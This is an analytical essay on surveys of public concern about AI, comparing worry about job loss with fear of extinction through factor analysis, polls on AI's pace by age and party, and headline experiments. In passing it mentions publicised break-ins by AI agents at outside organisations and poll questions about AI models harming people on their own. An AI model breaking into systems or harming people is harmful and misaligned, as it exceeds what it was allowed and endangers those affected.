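Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 through its own recruitment platform. Participants saw the 16 concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them most. The elimination of jobs came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth. Clearer Thinking defined superintelligence as AI that far surpasses humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilization, perhaps harmfully. About half of the participants also read a longer description of each concern, but their average rating was only 0.14 points higher, which could be due to chance.

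Every concern correlated positively with every other, and the average correlation was 0.48. People who were more worried than average about jobs also tended to be more worried about superintelligence, as well as about deepfakes, biased software and romances with chatbots.

Factor analysis starts from a table of such correlations. In the simplest version, a computer gives each question a weight and adds up each person's weighted answers, choosing the weights so that the total captures as much of the variation in the answers as possible. It then finds a second total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. These totals are the factors, and a question "loads on" a factor if answers to it correlate strongly with that total. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures. Each question contributes one unit of variation,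 so the eigenvalues for 16 questions add up to 16, and a factor with an eigenvalue of 8 captures half the variation.

Travis M. found that the first factor accounted for about 50% of the variation, far more than any other, and presented this as evidence of a general level of concern, in addition to the correlations. But the factor's share follows from those correlations, so it isn't separate evidence. If all 120 pairs of concerns correlated at exactly 0.48, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 15 × 0.48 = 8.2, or 51% of the total.

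This questionnaire could hardly have produced a separate factor for catastrophe, because a factor is something that several questions share and only the question on superintelligence was clearly about a catastrophe. The closest other questions were about autonomous weapons and people giving up more and more control to AI, but the longer description of giving up control used advertising and video recommendations as its examples. The study also had only one question directly about jobs.

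The shared answer scale may also have strengthened the first factor. Some people pick high numbers whatever the subject, and others stay near the middle. When all the questions use the same scale, these habits raise every correlation.

A few results hint at differences between the concerns. More spiritual participants were more concerned about autonomous weapons (a correlation of 0.25) and superintelligence (0.20), but the study lists no such link for jobs. However, it lists only correlations stronger than 0.15, so the difference may be very small. Background traits such as age, education, income and politics together accounted for only 8% of the differences in people's average concern.

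Travis M. also asked participants how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. 43% were more concerned about society, 54% were equally concerned about both, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Because that last group is so small, the answers seem to reflect a single attitude, with people needing a higher level of overall concern to worry about their own lives than about society. The pattern would be similar if everyone who feared extinction also feared for jobs.

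The same comparison for jobs and superintelligence would be a useful test. If many people were more worried about superintelligence than about jobs, a single concern about AI that must be stronger before people worry about superintelligence would not explain the answers well. Clearer Thinking has the data needed for this comparison but hasn't published it.

### How one strong factor can hide two attitudes

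Suppose a survey asks two questions about jobs and two about catastrophe, and the answers correlate at 0.7 within each pair and 0.5 across the pairs.

| | Jobs 1 | Jobs 2 | Catastrophe 1 | Catastrophe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jobs 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Catastrophe 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

The first factor here is the sum of all four answers, and its eigenvalue is the total of any row, 1 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.7. The second is the difference between the job answers and the catastrophe answers, with an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.7. The other two are the differences between the answers within each pair, each with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The first factor therefore accounts for 2.7 / 4 = 67.5% of the variation, a larger share than in Clearer Thinking's survey.

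The four questions do not all measure a single attitude equally well. If they did, the six correlations between them would be the same. The best single prediction for every pair is 0.57, but questions on the same subject correlate more strongly than that, and questions on different subjects correlate less strongly.

Assuming two underlying attitudes, one about jobs and one about catastrophe, reproduces the correlations in the table exactly. If two equally good questions about the same attitude correlate at 0.7, each has a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation of 0.5 between a job question and a catastrophe question equals the true correlation between the two attitudes multiplied by √(0.7 × 0.7), which accounts for measurement error. The true correlation is therefore 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

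That correlation is high, but many people could still hold one concern without much of the other. If both attitudes follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people are above average on one and below average on the other.

The number of factors also depends on how many questions the researcher asks. A common rule of thumb is to keep only factors with an eigenvalue above 1, which in this example leaves one. If the survey had four questions on each subject, with the same correlations, the first two eigenvalues would be 5.1 and 1.1, and the researcher would keep both factors even though the respondents and their attitudes were the same.

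### Hoes and Gilardi's two factors

Hoes and Gilardi report in one sentence that ratings of existential and immediate risks load on different factors. The result probably comes from their third study, of 4,800 Americans, because it was the only one in which each person rated every statement about each kind of risk.

Their article doesn't give the correlation between the two factors, which matters because the two kinds of risk could load on different factors whether the attitudes behind them correlated at 0.1 or at 0.7. At 0.1 the two fears would be nearly unrelated, while at 0.7 most people who were more worried than average about one would also be more worried than average about the other. Some versions of factor analysis also force the factors to be uncorrelated, so their results can't show how much the attitudes overlap.

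Part of the split may come from how unlikely people thought the existential risks were. Questions whose average answers differ tend to correlate less strongly, even when they measure the same attitude, and factor analysis can then produce an extra factor. This effect is strongest with yes-or-no questions, so it is probably modest here, where people answered on five- or ten-point scales.

The immediate risks included bias and misinformation as well as job losses, so finding separate factors for existential and immediate risks doesn't show that fear for jobs in particular is separate from fear of extinction. A question about all human work disappearing might correlate about equally with both factors.

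The two studies also differed in what they asked. Clearer Thinking's participants said how concerned they were, while Hoes and Gilardi's rated how likely AI's possible effects were and how large their impact would be. Questions about concern probably produce a stronger general factor, because an anxious person can be concerned about everything on a list and still think some of it is unlikely. If so, people may distinguish job loss from extinction more clearly when they make predictions than when they report concern.

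Clearer Thinking's average correlation of 0.48 could reflect one attitude or two. If each of its questions had a reliability of 0.7, two concerns with that correlation would have a true correlation of 0.69, about the same as in the worked example. If the reliability were only 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.96, and the two concerns would be almost indistinguishable. The survey asked about each concern only once, so we can't tell which reliability is closer to the truth.

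### Agreement with different warnings

A larger survey shows that most of the public, unlike some advocates, doesn't treat existential risk and AI ethics as rival causes. Rethink Priorities questioned about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 for its Pulse survey, and weighted the results to match the population. It asked 2,818 of them to rate statements about AI from −3 to +3. All 2,818 saw the statements on danger and acceleration, and each saw one of two versions of the statement on ethics.

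| View in the statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Ethics: problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations are a concern | 1.4 |
| Danger: AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation: AI ethics deserves attention over more speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Acceleration: develop AI faster for its benefits instead of focusing on risks | −0.3 |

People who agreed with one warning tended to agree with the others and to disagree with acceleration. This held even for "ethics over speculation", which plays down severe dangers. People who agreed with it were more likely than others to agree that AI poses significant danger.

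Rethink Priorities suggests that ordinary people have a broad tendency to be concerned about AI, unlike advocates who specialise in one risk and sometimes disparage work on the other. Responses to the two versions of the ethics statement support this. The version without the comparison to speculative harms got more agreement and correlated more strongly with the danger statement.

A habit of agreeing with whatever a survey proposes would also make the warnings correlate. But it can't explain all of the results, because people with that habit would agree with acceleration too, which correlated negatively with every warning.

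The Pulse results are good evidence against the idea that people who fear one kind of harm dismiss the other. They are weaker evidence that a single attitude underlies both worries, because two overlapping attitudes would also produce positive correlations. None of the statements was mainly about jobs, so the results concern ethics and severe danger more than disruption.

People can also agree with a warning without worrying much. In the same survey, 37% said they worried only a little about AI's effects on their lives and society, and 19% said not at all. Together they make up a 56% majority, lower than the 72% in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll. People who worried more did tend to agree more with the warnings.

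### What the standard scales combine

Psychologists have developed several questionnaires on fear of AI, and many combine fears of catastrophe and job loss into one score. Montag and Elhai (2025), in *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, asked 1,048 German-speaking adults whether they feared AI, whether it would destroy humanity and whether it would eliminate many jobs. As with the risk scale in *Beyond Killer Robots*, the total doesn't show which of these harms a person fears.

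Researchers usually defend such a score with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that normally runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the answers correlate more strongly. It also rises when the scale has more questions. For a scale with k questions and an average correlation of r,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The formula also works in reverse, so a published alpha gives a rough average correlation. The table lists these estimates for Montag and Elhai's study and three others. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* uses the same three-item scale. Palm and colleagues combined eight concerns in their American survey, and *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study in China, averages eight perceived risks.

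| Study | What the score combines | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montag and Elhai | 3 items, on fear, destruction of humankind and job losses | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* | The same 3 items | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Palm and colleagues | 8 items, including losing one's own job and robots becoming conscious | 0.87 | 0.46 |
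| *Beyond Risk Reduction* | 8 items, including job displacement, privacy and bias | 0.82 | 0.36 |

The scale in *Beyond Risk Reduction* has a higher alpha than Montag and Elhai's because it has more questions, even though its answers seem to correlate less with each other. A high alpha also doesn't prove that a scale measures one attitude. The four questions in the worked example are designed to measure two attitudes, yet their alpha is 0.84, higher than that of three of these four scales.

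Questionnaires that separate attitudes to AI often separate hope from fear. *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend* describes one by Schepman and Rodway, in which factor analysis produced a positive factor and a negative one that combines worry, lack of control and mistrust. Among the social media users in Montag and Elhai's sample, acceptance and fear of AI correlated at about −0.5, so even these were not simply opposites.

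Another questionnaire, the AI Anxiety Scale, measures anxiety about job replacement separately. According to *Born to Fear the Machine?*, the full scale has 21 items. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) reports students' answers to 11 of them, which cover anxiety about learning to use AI and about job replacement. Neither score directly measures fear of extinction.

The job score also includes the statements that AI may make us dependent and "may make us even lazier". The laziness statement had the highest average of all 11 items. *Born to Fear the Machine?* quotes a similar statement, "Robots may make us even lazier", from a questionnaire on robots, where it counts as a worry about society. Researchers choose factor names, so it is worth reading the items before treating a high "job replacement" score as evidence of fear for jobs.

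The phrase "AI anxiety" can mislead in the same way. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, surveyed 400 students in southwest China and found that more anxious students depended more on AI. They describe this anxiety partly as a fear that AI will devalue students' academic work and displace them from future careers. Their result is not evidence that students who fear human extinction depend more on AI.

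Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, criticised an earlier American scale for mixing robots that act on their own with robots that replace workers. They designed a replacement and tested it on 891 people in Germany. The new scale has separate factors for AI that recognises patterns, predicts, recommends or decides. Respondents felt more threatened by AI that decided on a medical treatment than by AI that only recommended one.

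Kieslich and colleagues found four factors because they wrote questions about four functions. They didn't ask about different kinds of harm in a way that could separate concern about job loss from concern about extinction. Factor analysis can show that people don't make a distinction the researcher expected, but it can't detect one that the questions didn't cover.

### Groups with different levels or different patterns

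Latent class analysis sorts people, rather than questions, into groups with similar answers. It can show whether different people fear different things or whether some people are just more worried about everything.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* applies the method to 5,255 members of Pew's probability-based panel, surveyed in August 2024, and identifies four groups. The analysis used their ratings of concern about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, reduced human connection and job loss, along with their trust in AI, their views on regulation and whether they were more excited or concerned.

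| Group | Share | Usual answers on the six concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about all six |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about all six |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | The highest levels of concern |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread out, often with little concern |

These groups differ mainly in how worried they are. In each of the two groups that together make up 60% of the public, the typical answer is the same for all six concerns. No group worries a lot about jobs but little about bias, or the reverse.

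The survey had no question about extinction or loss of human control, so it doesn't settle whether people have a single attitude to AI's risks. All six concerns are about things that AI is already said to do, so the result suggests at most that people don't divide sharply by which immediate harms worry them. The Seismic Foundation, which asked different questions and sorted people into 20 groups, did find some groups that worried about different things.

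The method can also miss small groups. The researchers required every group to contain more than 5% of the sample, and they rejected a five-group solution partly because its smallest group had only 1.5%. This rule is sensible because tiny groups are often accidents of the sample, but if 3% of Americans feared extinction and not job loss, an analysis with the same rule would not give them their own group. The fit also kept improving up to seven groups, the most the researchers tried, so four is a practical choice rather than the number of groups into which public attitudes naturally divide.

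### Where views on pace fit

Researchers could test views on pace in the same way, by including several questions about how fast people want AI to develop alongside questions on jobs and catastrophe. Neither Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns nor the six in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* include any. The Pulse statement on acceleration comes closest, but it presents faster development "instead of" a focus on risks, so someone who takes the risks seriously and still wants AI to develop faster has no good answer. Part of the negative correlation between the acceleration statement and the warnings therefore comes from the wording.

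One Pulse result suggests that a group can worry more about AI without being more opposed to speeding it up. Asian American adults reported more worry than white adults, but they and people aged 18 to 24 were the only groups with slightly positive views of acceleration on average. This evidence is tentative because the summary and main text of Rethink Priorities' report contradict each other on whether white or non-white adults worry more.

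*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the AIMS survey of American adults, which covered both threat and pace. A supplementary wave of 1,099 people in 2023 included extra policy questions, some of them on slowing AI down. Nobody could take part in more than one wave, so the answers to these questions can't be correlated with answers from the two main waves.

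Views on regulation are the closest measure of views on pace in the Pew data, and they were only weakly related to concern. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* measures this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Concern about job loss had an association of 0.33 to 0.38 with the other five concerns, but only 0.11 with opinions on whether regulation had gone far enough. Some of the gap is probably because the concern questions all used the same five answer options, while the regulation question had three different ones.

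Palm and colleagues asked people how far they supported "the further development" of AI, separately from how concerned they were, and compared what predicted each. After allowing for other traits, people who used AI tools scored 0.86 points higher on support but only 0.26 points lower on concern, both on scales from 1 to 7. The concern score is an average of eight answers, which usually varies less than a single answer, so some difference of this kind is likely even if the two attitudes are closely linked.

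The pattern was reversed for people who thought scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. Each extra point of agreement went with 0.22 points more concern but only 0.07 points less support for development. More religious people were also more concerned, but no less supportive. Worry about AI and opposition to developing it therefore seem at least partly separate. However, the question about "further development" covers whether AI should advance, not how fast.

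## Who wants AI to slow down, and which worry goes with it

People may say AI is developing too fast because they fear for their jobs or for humanity, because they doubt that anyone is in charge, or because they dislike so much change at once. Each reason should produce a different pattern when poll answers are broken down by job worry, age and party. The published breakdowns are enough to reject some simple explanations, but not to choose between the rest.

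### Four reasons for wanting a slower pace

| Reason | Who should be likeliest to say "too fast" | What should change their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fear for jobs | People who work or want to, especially in jobs that AI can do | Secure work, or generous support for people who lose it |
| Fear of catastrophe | People who think AI could escape control or kill on a huge scale, whatever their job | Good evidence that the most advanced systems are safe |
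| Distrust of companies and government | People who think nobody competent is supervising AI, including opponents of the party in power | Rules they trust, even if AI advances just as quickly |
| Dislike of rapid change | People who also find other changes too fast, probably older on average | Time to adjust |

These reasons are hard to separate. A worker may distrust AI companies because she thinks they want to replace her. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of Americans said AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, so at least 56% believed both. In the same poll, 71% said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% thought they wanted both power and such advances.

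Distrust of companies seems about as common as concern about jobs. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 74% were very or somewhat concerned about the concentration of power in technology companies, 76% about AI replacing human jobs, and 45% about extinction. Many people also doubt the government. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a January Fox News poll in which most voters thought AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate properly. Because that wording ties "too fast" to the government's ability to regulate, the result is better evidence of low confidence in government than of a wish for slower AI.

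*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who uses AI to create assignments. She is frustrated that President Trump opposes regulating AI, and wants protection for children, teenagers and privacy. Good rules might satisfy her even if AI kept advancing at the same speed.

Dislike of rapid change is the hardest reason to identify, because people with any of the other three would also say that AI is changing too fast. To detect it, a pollster would have to ask about other changes, such as whether self-service checkouts spread too fast. People who think everything changes too fast probably aren't thinking of extinction when they say the same about AI.

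### How many people could hold both views

In May 2026, 71% of respondents told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In mid-2025, 43% had told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. If both figures describe the same public, at least 28% of people (71 − 43) say AI is moving too fast but aren't concerned about it ending the human race.

Between a fifth and three-fifths of the "too fast" group are also concerned about extinction, and the totals don't allow a narrower estimate. The overlap is 43% of all respondents if everyone concerned about extinction also says "too fast", and 14% (43 − 29) if all 29% who don't say "too fast" are concerned about extinction.

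These figures come from different polls taken about a year apart. If YouGov's 45% from spring 2026 is used instead, at least 26% say "too fast" without having the concern, and between 16% and 45% say "too fast" and have it. Those two polls are closer in time, but they still surveyed different people.

The wording of the extinction question matters much more than the date of the poll. In late September, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and Quinnipiac University reported that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. If both figures are right, at least 37% of the public must hold both views, and everyone who says "too fast" could also be concerned about human survival. Different pairs of polls can support the claim that a majority fears extinction or the claim that it doesn't.

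A poll that asked the same people about both pace and extinction is safer to use. YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June also asked about a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning of extinction, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. In that poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, while 22% agreed with Yudkowsky's claim and 50% disagreed. At least 43% of Americans therefore said "too quickly" without agreeing with him, and at least 15% said it while disagreeing with him.

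However, Yudkowsky's claim is far stronger than concern about extinction. Someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at 10% should disagree with it, but could still want AI to slow down because of that risk. The poll rules out that most people who want slower AI are convinced it will kill everyone, but most of them could still be worried that it might.

In the 9–11 May poll, The Economist/YouGov asked how worried people were about AI "replacing jobs that you and your family depend upon", and 25% were very worried, 26% somewhat, 25% slightly and 24% not at all. Since 71% of the same sample said "too fast", at least 47% of the public, or two-thirds of the "too fast" group, said so and were at least slightly worried about their family's jobs. But only 25% of the public were very worried, so at least 46% said "too fast" without being very worried about those jobs.

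Neither acute fear for the family's income nor certainty of extinction can account for most of the majority who want AI to slow down, but milder versions of either worry could.

### Job worry and pessimism

YouGov reported how pessimism varied with job worry in its May poll. It has not reported how answers about the pace of AI varied with job worry, which would be the most useful breakdown here.

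| Worry about AI replacing the family's jobs | Share of the public | Pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 25% | 74% |
| Somewhat or slightly worried | 51% | 48% |
| Not worried at all | 24% | 35% |

People who were very worried about their family's jobs were about twice as likely to be pessimistic as those who weren't worried. But they make up only about 36% of pessimists, because fewer people were very worried than mildly worried. Another 16% of pessimists weren't worried about their family's jobs at all, so something else must have made them pessimistic.

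Doubt that everyone will benefit from AI is much more common among pessimists. In the same poll, 64% of Americans thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains for everyone, and 69% of those doubters were pessimistic, so doubters made up more than four-fifths of all pessimists. Someone who has a safe job and isn't thinking about extinction can still hold this view, perhaps because they expect a few companies to keep the money.

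Being pessimistic about AI is also different from wanting it to slow down. At least 20% of the public said AI was moving too fast without being pessimistic about it, since 71% said "too fast" and 51% were pessimistic. These people might expect AI to turn out well if society has time to prepare. A pessimist might also see no point in a slowdown, if it would only postpone the damage.

CBS News found a similar link in its September poll. People who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it, and people who wanted the government to restrict AI rather than promote it were especially concerned about jobs. Wanting restrictions is closer to wanting a slowdown than pessimism is, but a government can restrict how employers use AI without slowing its development.

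Neither result shows that fear for jobs causes people to want restrictions. Someone who already dislikes AI, or the people who sell it, may be quick both to believe that it will destroy jobs and to support restrictions. Since almost all concerns about AI tend to rise together, we would expect people who fear extinction to be more pessimistic and more supportive of restrictions too. To show that fear for jobs matters more, a pollster would have to report the comparison for both fears from the same poll.

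### The conflict over age

Age may help separate dislike of rapid change from fear for jobs as reasons for wanting AI to slow down, because retired people have no job to lose. In YouGov's May poll, adults 65 and over were the most likely to say AI was moving too fast (79%), and adults under 30 were the least likely (64%). Yet 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about jobs they rely on, a higher share than in the public as a whole. This pattern fits dislike of rapid change better than fear for jobs.

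AP-NORC's September poll suggests the opposite. Pointer reports for The Epoch Times that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over think AI "should be slowed", but the poll asked whether AI is developing too fast.

Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. If each age group made up about a fifth of its sample, the margin of error on the gap between young and old would be about 11 points in YouGov's poll and 9 in AP-NORC's. YouGov's 15-point gap is clearly larger than its margin, and AP-NORC's 10-point gap is only just larger. YouGov found a similar pattern when it worded the question differently three weeks later. In that poll, 28% of adults under 45 said the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults.

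The share of young people who said "too fast" was only 6 points higher in September than in the earlier poll, while the share of older people was 19 points lower. AI agents' break-ins at outside organisations became public between the two polls, but they probably don't explain these differences, because alarming news should not have made older people more relaxed about the speed of AI.

The wording may have played some part, since AP-NORC mentioned the United States, which may have made people think of China. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important. Older Americans lean Republican, so some may have held back from saying that American AI should go slower.

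A difference between the panels explains more of the evidence, because the same reversal appears on other questions. Ipsos, like AP-NORC, uses a probability-based panel, and The Pulse of NH gives age breakdowns from the October poll Ipsos ran for ABC News and The Washington Post.

| Answer | Poll in 2026 | Under 30 | Older group | Young minus old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, May | 64% | 79% (65 and over) | −15 |
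| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 70% | 60% (60 and over) | +10 |
| Oppose a data center in their community | YouGov, May–June | 50% | 62% (30 and over) | −12 |
| Oppose a data center in their community | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 80% | 69% (65 and over) | +11 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov, March–April | 44% | 44% (65 and over) | 0 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 65% | 53% (40 and over) | +12 |

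In all three pairs, young people look more hostile to AI, relative to older people, in the probability-based poll. That poll is also the later one in each pair, so we can't tell from the table alone whether the difference comes from the panels or from young people turning against AI over the summer.

Several polls about job numbers taken before news of the break-ins already showed different age patterns in the two kinds of sample. In May, CBS News (2026) found that younger people in its YouGov sample were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs. But Quinnipiac University, which calls random telephone numbers, had found in March that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs. In late June, the Pew Research Center's probability-based panel also showed that people aged 65 and over were less pessimistic about jobs than those aged 30 to 49.

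Young people who volunteer for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, but that would not explain everything, because young adults have also become more negative in surveys that track opinion over time. Gallup (2026) found that they had grown more sceptical in 2026 about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs, and McClain and Park report that young adults' concern was still rising in June. YouGov and AP-NORC could settle the matter by asking an identically worded question in the same week.

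Even a reliable age pattern would be weak evidence of why individuals want AI to slow down. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of people under 30 are worried about jobs, and that 80% of the worried and 40% of the rest say "too fast". Then 64% of the under-30s say "too fast", as in YouGov's May poll. Suppose also that only 30% of people over 65 are worried about jobs, and that 93% of the worried and 73% of the rest say "too fast". Then 79% of the over-65s say it. In both age groups, people who worry about jobs are more likely to want a slower pace, yet the younger group, which is more worried overall, is less likely to want one.

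### Party

Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to object to the pace of AI in every 2026 poll with published party figures, but the size of the gap varies widely. Labow gives the figures for AP-NORC.

| Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 76% | not reported | 54% |

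The partisan gap grew from 5 to 9 points in spring to 22 points in September, almost entirely because fewer Republicans said "too fast". President Trump was resisting a slowdown by then, and Republican voters may have followed him. But CBS News reported that views of AI didn't closely follow partisanship in its poll a week before AP-NORC's. So some of the wider gap is probably due to the panel or the question's wording, which mentioned the United States.

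The party gap on pace looks more like the gaps on extinction and regulation than the one on jobs. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, majorities in every party saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. The parties differed more on human extinction, which 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans considered a high risk. The gap was wider on regulation, where 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little. But the parties were also far apart on one kind of disruption: 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality.

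The gap over regulation fits the idea that distrust of the government makes people want a slower pace, since 92% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. If so, under a president Democrats trusted, some of them might become more relaxed about the speed of AI and some Republicans less relaxed. But party loyalty could also shape all of these answers without any of them causing another. Pessimism also differed by party in YouGov's May poll, at 59% among Democrats and 46% among Republicans.

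### Separating the reasons statistically

The most relevant regression available estimates how strongly each of several factors goes with support for AI regulation when the others stay the same. For this analysis, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 survey respondents in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 how far they agreed that AI requires regulation.

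Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk, people who knew more about it, and people who were older, richer or better educated. Occupation, political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no significant difference.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that occupation doesn't matter because concern about losing jobs is widespread, so people in safe occupations share it. Another explanation is that fear for one's own job does little to increase support for regulation. Broad occupational groups are also a crude measure of exposure to AI, since a translator and a surgeon may both count as professionals. Scoring each person's job by how many of its tasks AI can perform would be a better way to find out whether workers at risk of automation want technological change slowed.

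The result for trust is evidence against the idea that distrust of companies drives demand for regulation, but it is not decisive. Distrust may lead people to see AI as risky, and because the regression holds perceived risk constant, it would miss any effect of distrust that works this way. The measure of perceived risk also combines job loss with catastrophe. Someone can agree that AI requires regulation and still be happy for it to advance quickly.

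Lundgren and Tallberg also had respondents choose between hypothetical regulations, and respondents favored those aimed at safety over those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. This choice is closer to a question about pace, but respondents could again have taken "safety" to mean protecting jobs or protecting human survival.

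*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has a better outcome measure. It averages agreement with three statements: one supports public campaigns to slow AI development, one supports regulation that slows it, and one, which is reverse-scored, opposes such regulation. The reversed statement partly offsets people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. The paper scores support for banning advanced AI separately, so respondents can favor slowing AI without favoring a ban.

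The analysis that would settle the matter would predict a score like this from job worry, catastrophic concern, distrust of companies and government, and dislike of change in general, all measured in the same people. It would also allow for age, party, employment and use of AI. With only the two worries, the weight that a regression gives to job worry is

weight = (J − r × C) / (1 − r²),

where J is the correlation between job worry and wanting a slower pace, C is the same correlation for catastrophic concern, and r is the correlation between the two worries. If J is 0.4, C is 0.3 and r is 0.5, job worry gets a weight of 0.33. Swapping J and C gives catastrophic concern a weight of only 0.13. The two correlations with pace look similar, but much of the link for catastrophic concern comes from people who also fear for jobs.

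Unreliable survey questions can badly distort this analysis. Suppose that only fear for jobs makes people want a slower pace, that the true correlation between the two is 0.5, and that fear for jobs and fear of catastrophe correlate at 0.7. If the job question has a reliability of 0.5 and the catastrophe question 0.9, the regression gives fear for jobs a weight of 0.25 and fear of catastrophe a weight of 0.21, even though fear of catastrophe has no influence. Researchers would need several questions on each worry to avoid this.

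In CBS News' September poll, the same people answered questions about slowing AI, job losses, AI models harming people on their own, and whether companies will manage AI responsibly. A regression on those answers would be a rough first test of which worries go with wanting AI to slow down. It would be rough because most of the possible reasons have only one question each, and CBS reported no question about dislike of change.

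## Experiments that try to move one concern without the other

Even a good regression can show at most that people who fear for their jobs also tend to want slower AI, so researchers have to run experiments to learn whether changing one attitude changes another. The most relevant experiments arose from a political dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes.

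### The distraction hypothesis

The argument that talk of catastrophic risk distracts from present harms starts from limited attention. People can follow only a few issues at once, they tend to follow the ones others are discussing, and legislators have time for only so many hearings and bills. Time spent on a superintelligence that doesn't exist can't go to hiring software that discriminates today. Critics also think technology companies benefit from the topic, perhaps because rules for hypothetical systems would cost them less than rules for the products they sell now. Hoes and Gilardi cite a version of the distraction argument from 2016, years before ChatGPT, which warned that misguided fears about AI could divert resources in unproductive directions.

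The opposing view is that worries about AI reinforce one another. Concern about extinction may draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI rather than from other worries about AI, and someone who reads that AI could escape human control may also become more suspicious of hiring software. In Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey, people who agreed with one warning about AI tended to agree with others, but that doesn't show that hearing one warning makes people more receptive to another.

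Both sides can find support in what governments did after the extinction statement of May 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. We don't know what either government would have done without the statement.

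An experiment can test the hypothesis for individual opinion, though not for governments. If reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms, the hypothesis is right.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with volunteers from Prolific, balancing each sample for ideology and gender and letting nobody take part twice.

| Study | Date in 2024 | Participants | What they rated |
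|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 Americans | Capability |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood and impact |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 Americans | Capability, likelihood and impact |

In each study, participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how they were written. They preregistered 69 hypotheses across the studies, recording them in advance so that they couldn't pick the ones the data happened to support.

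The capability question is about what AI "will cause or be capable of causing". Hoes and Gilardi split it after Study 1 because they suspected it mixed likelihood with impact. It also mixes what AI could do with what it will do, so someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, but is nearly sure that people will prevent it, could reasonably give a high or a low answer.

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values for the number of tests, because 69 tests of headlines with no effect would produce three or four results below 0.05 by chance.

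| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
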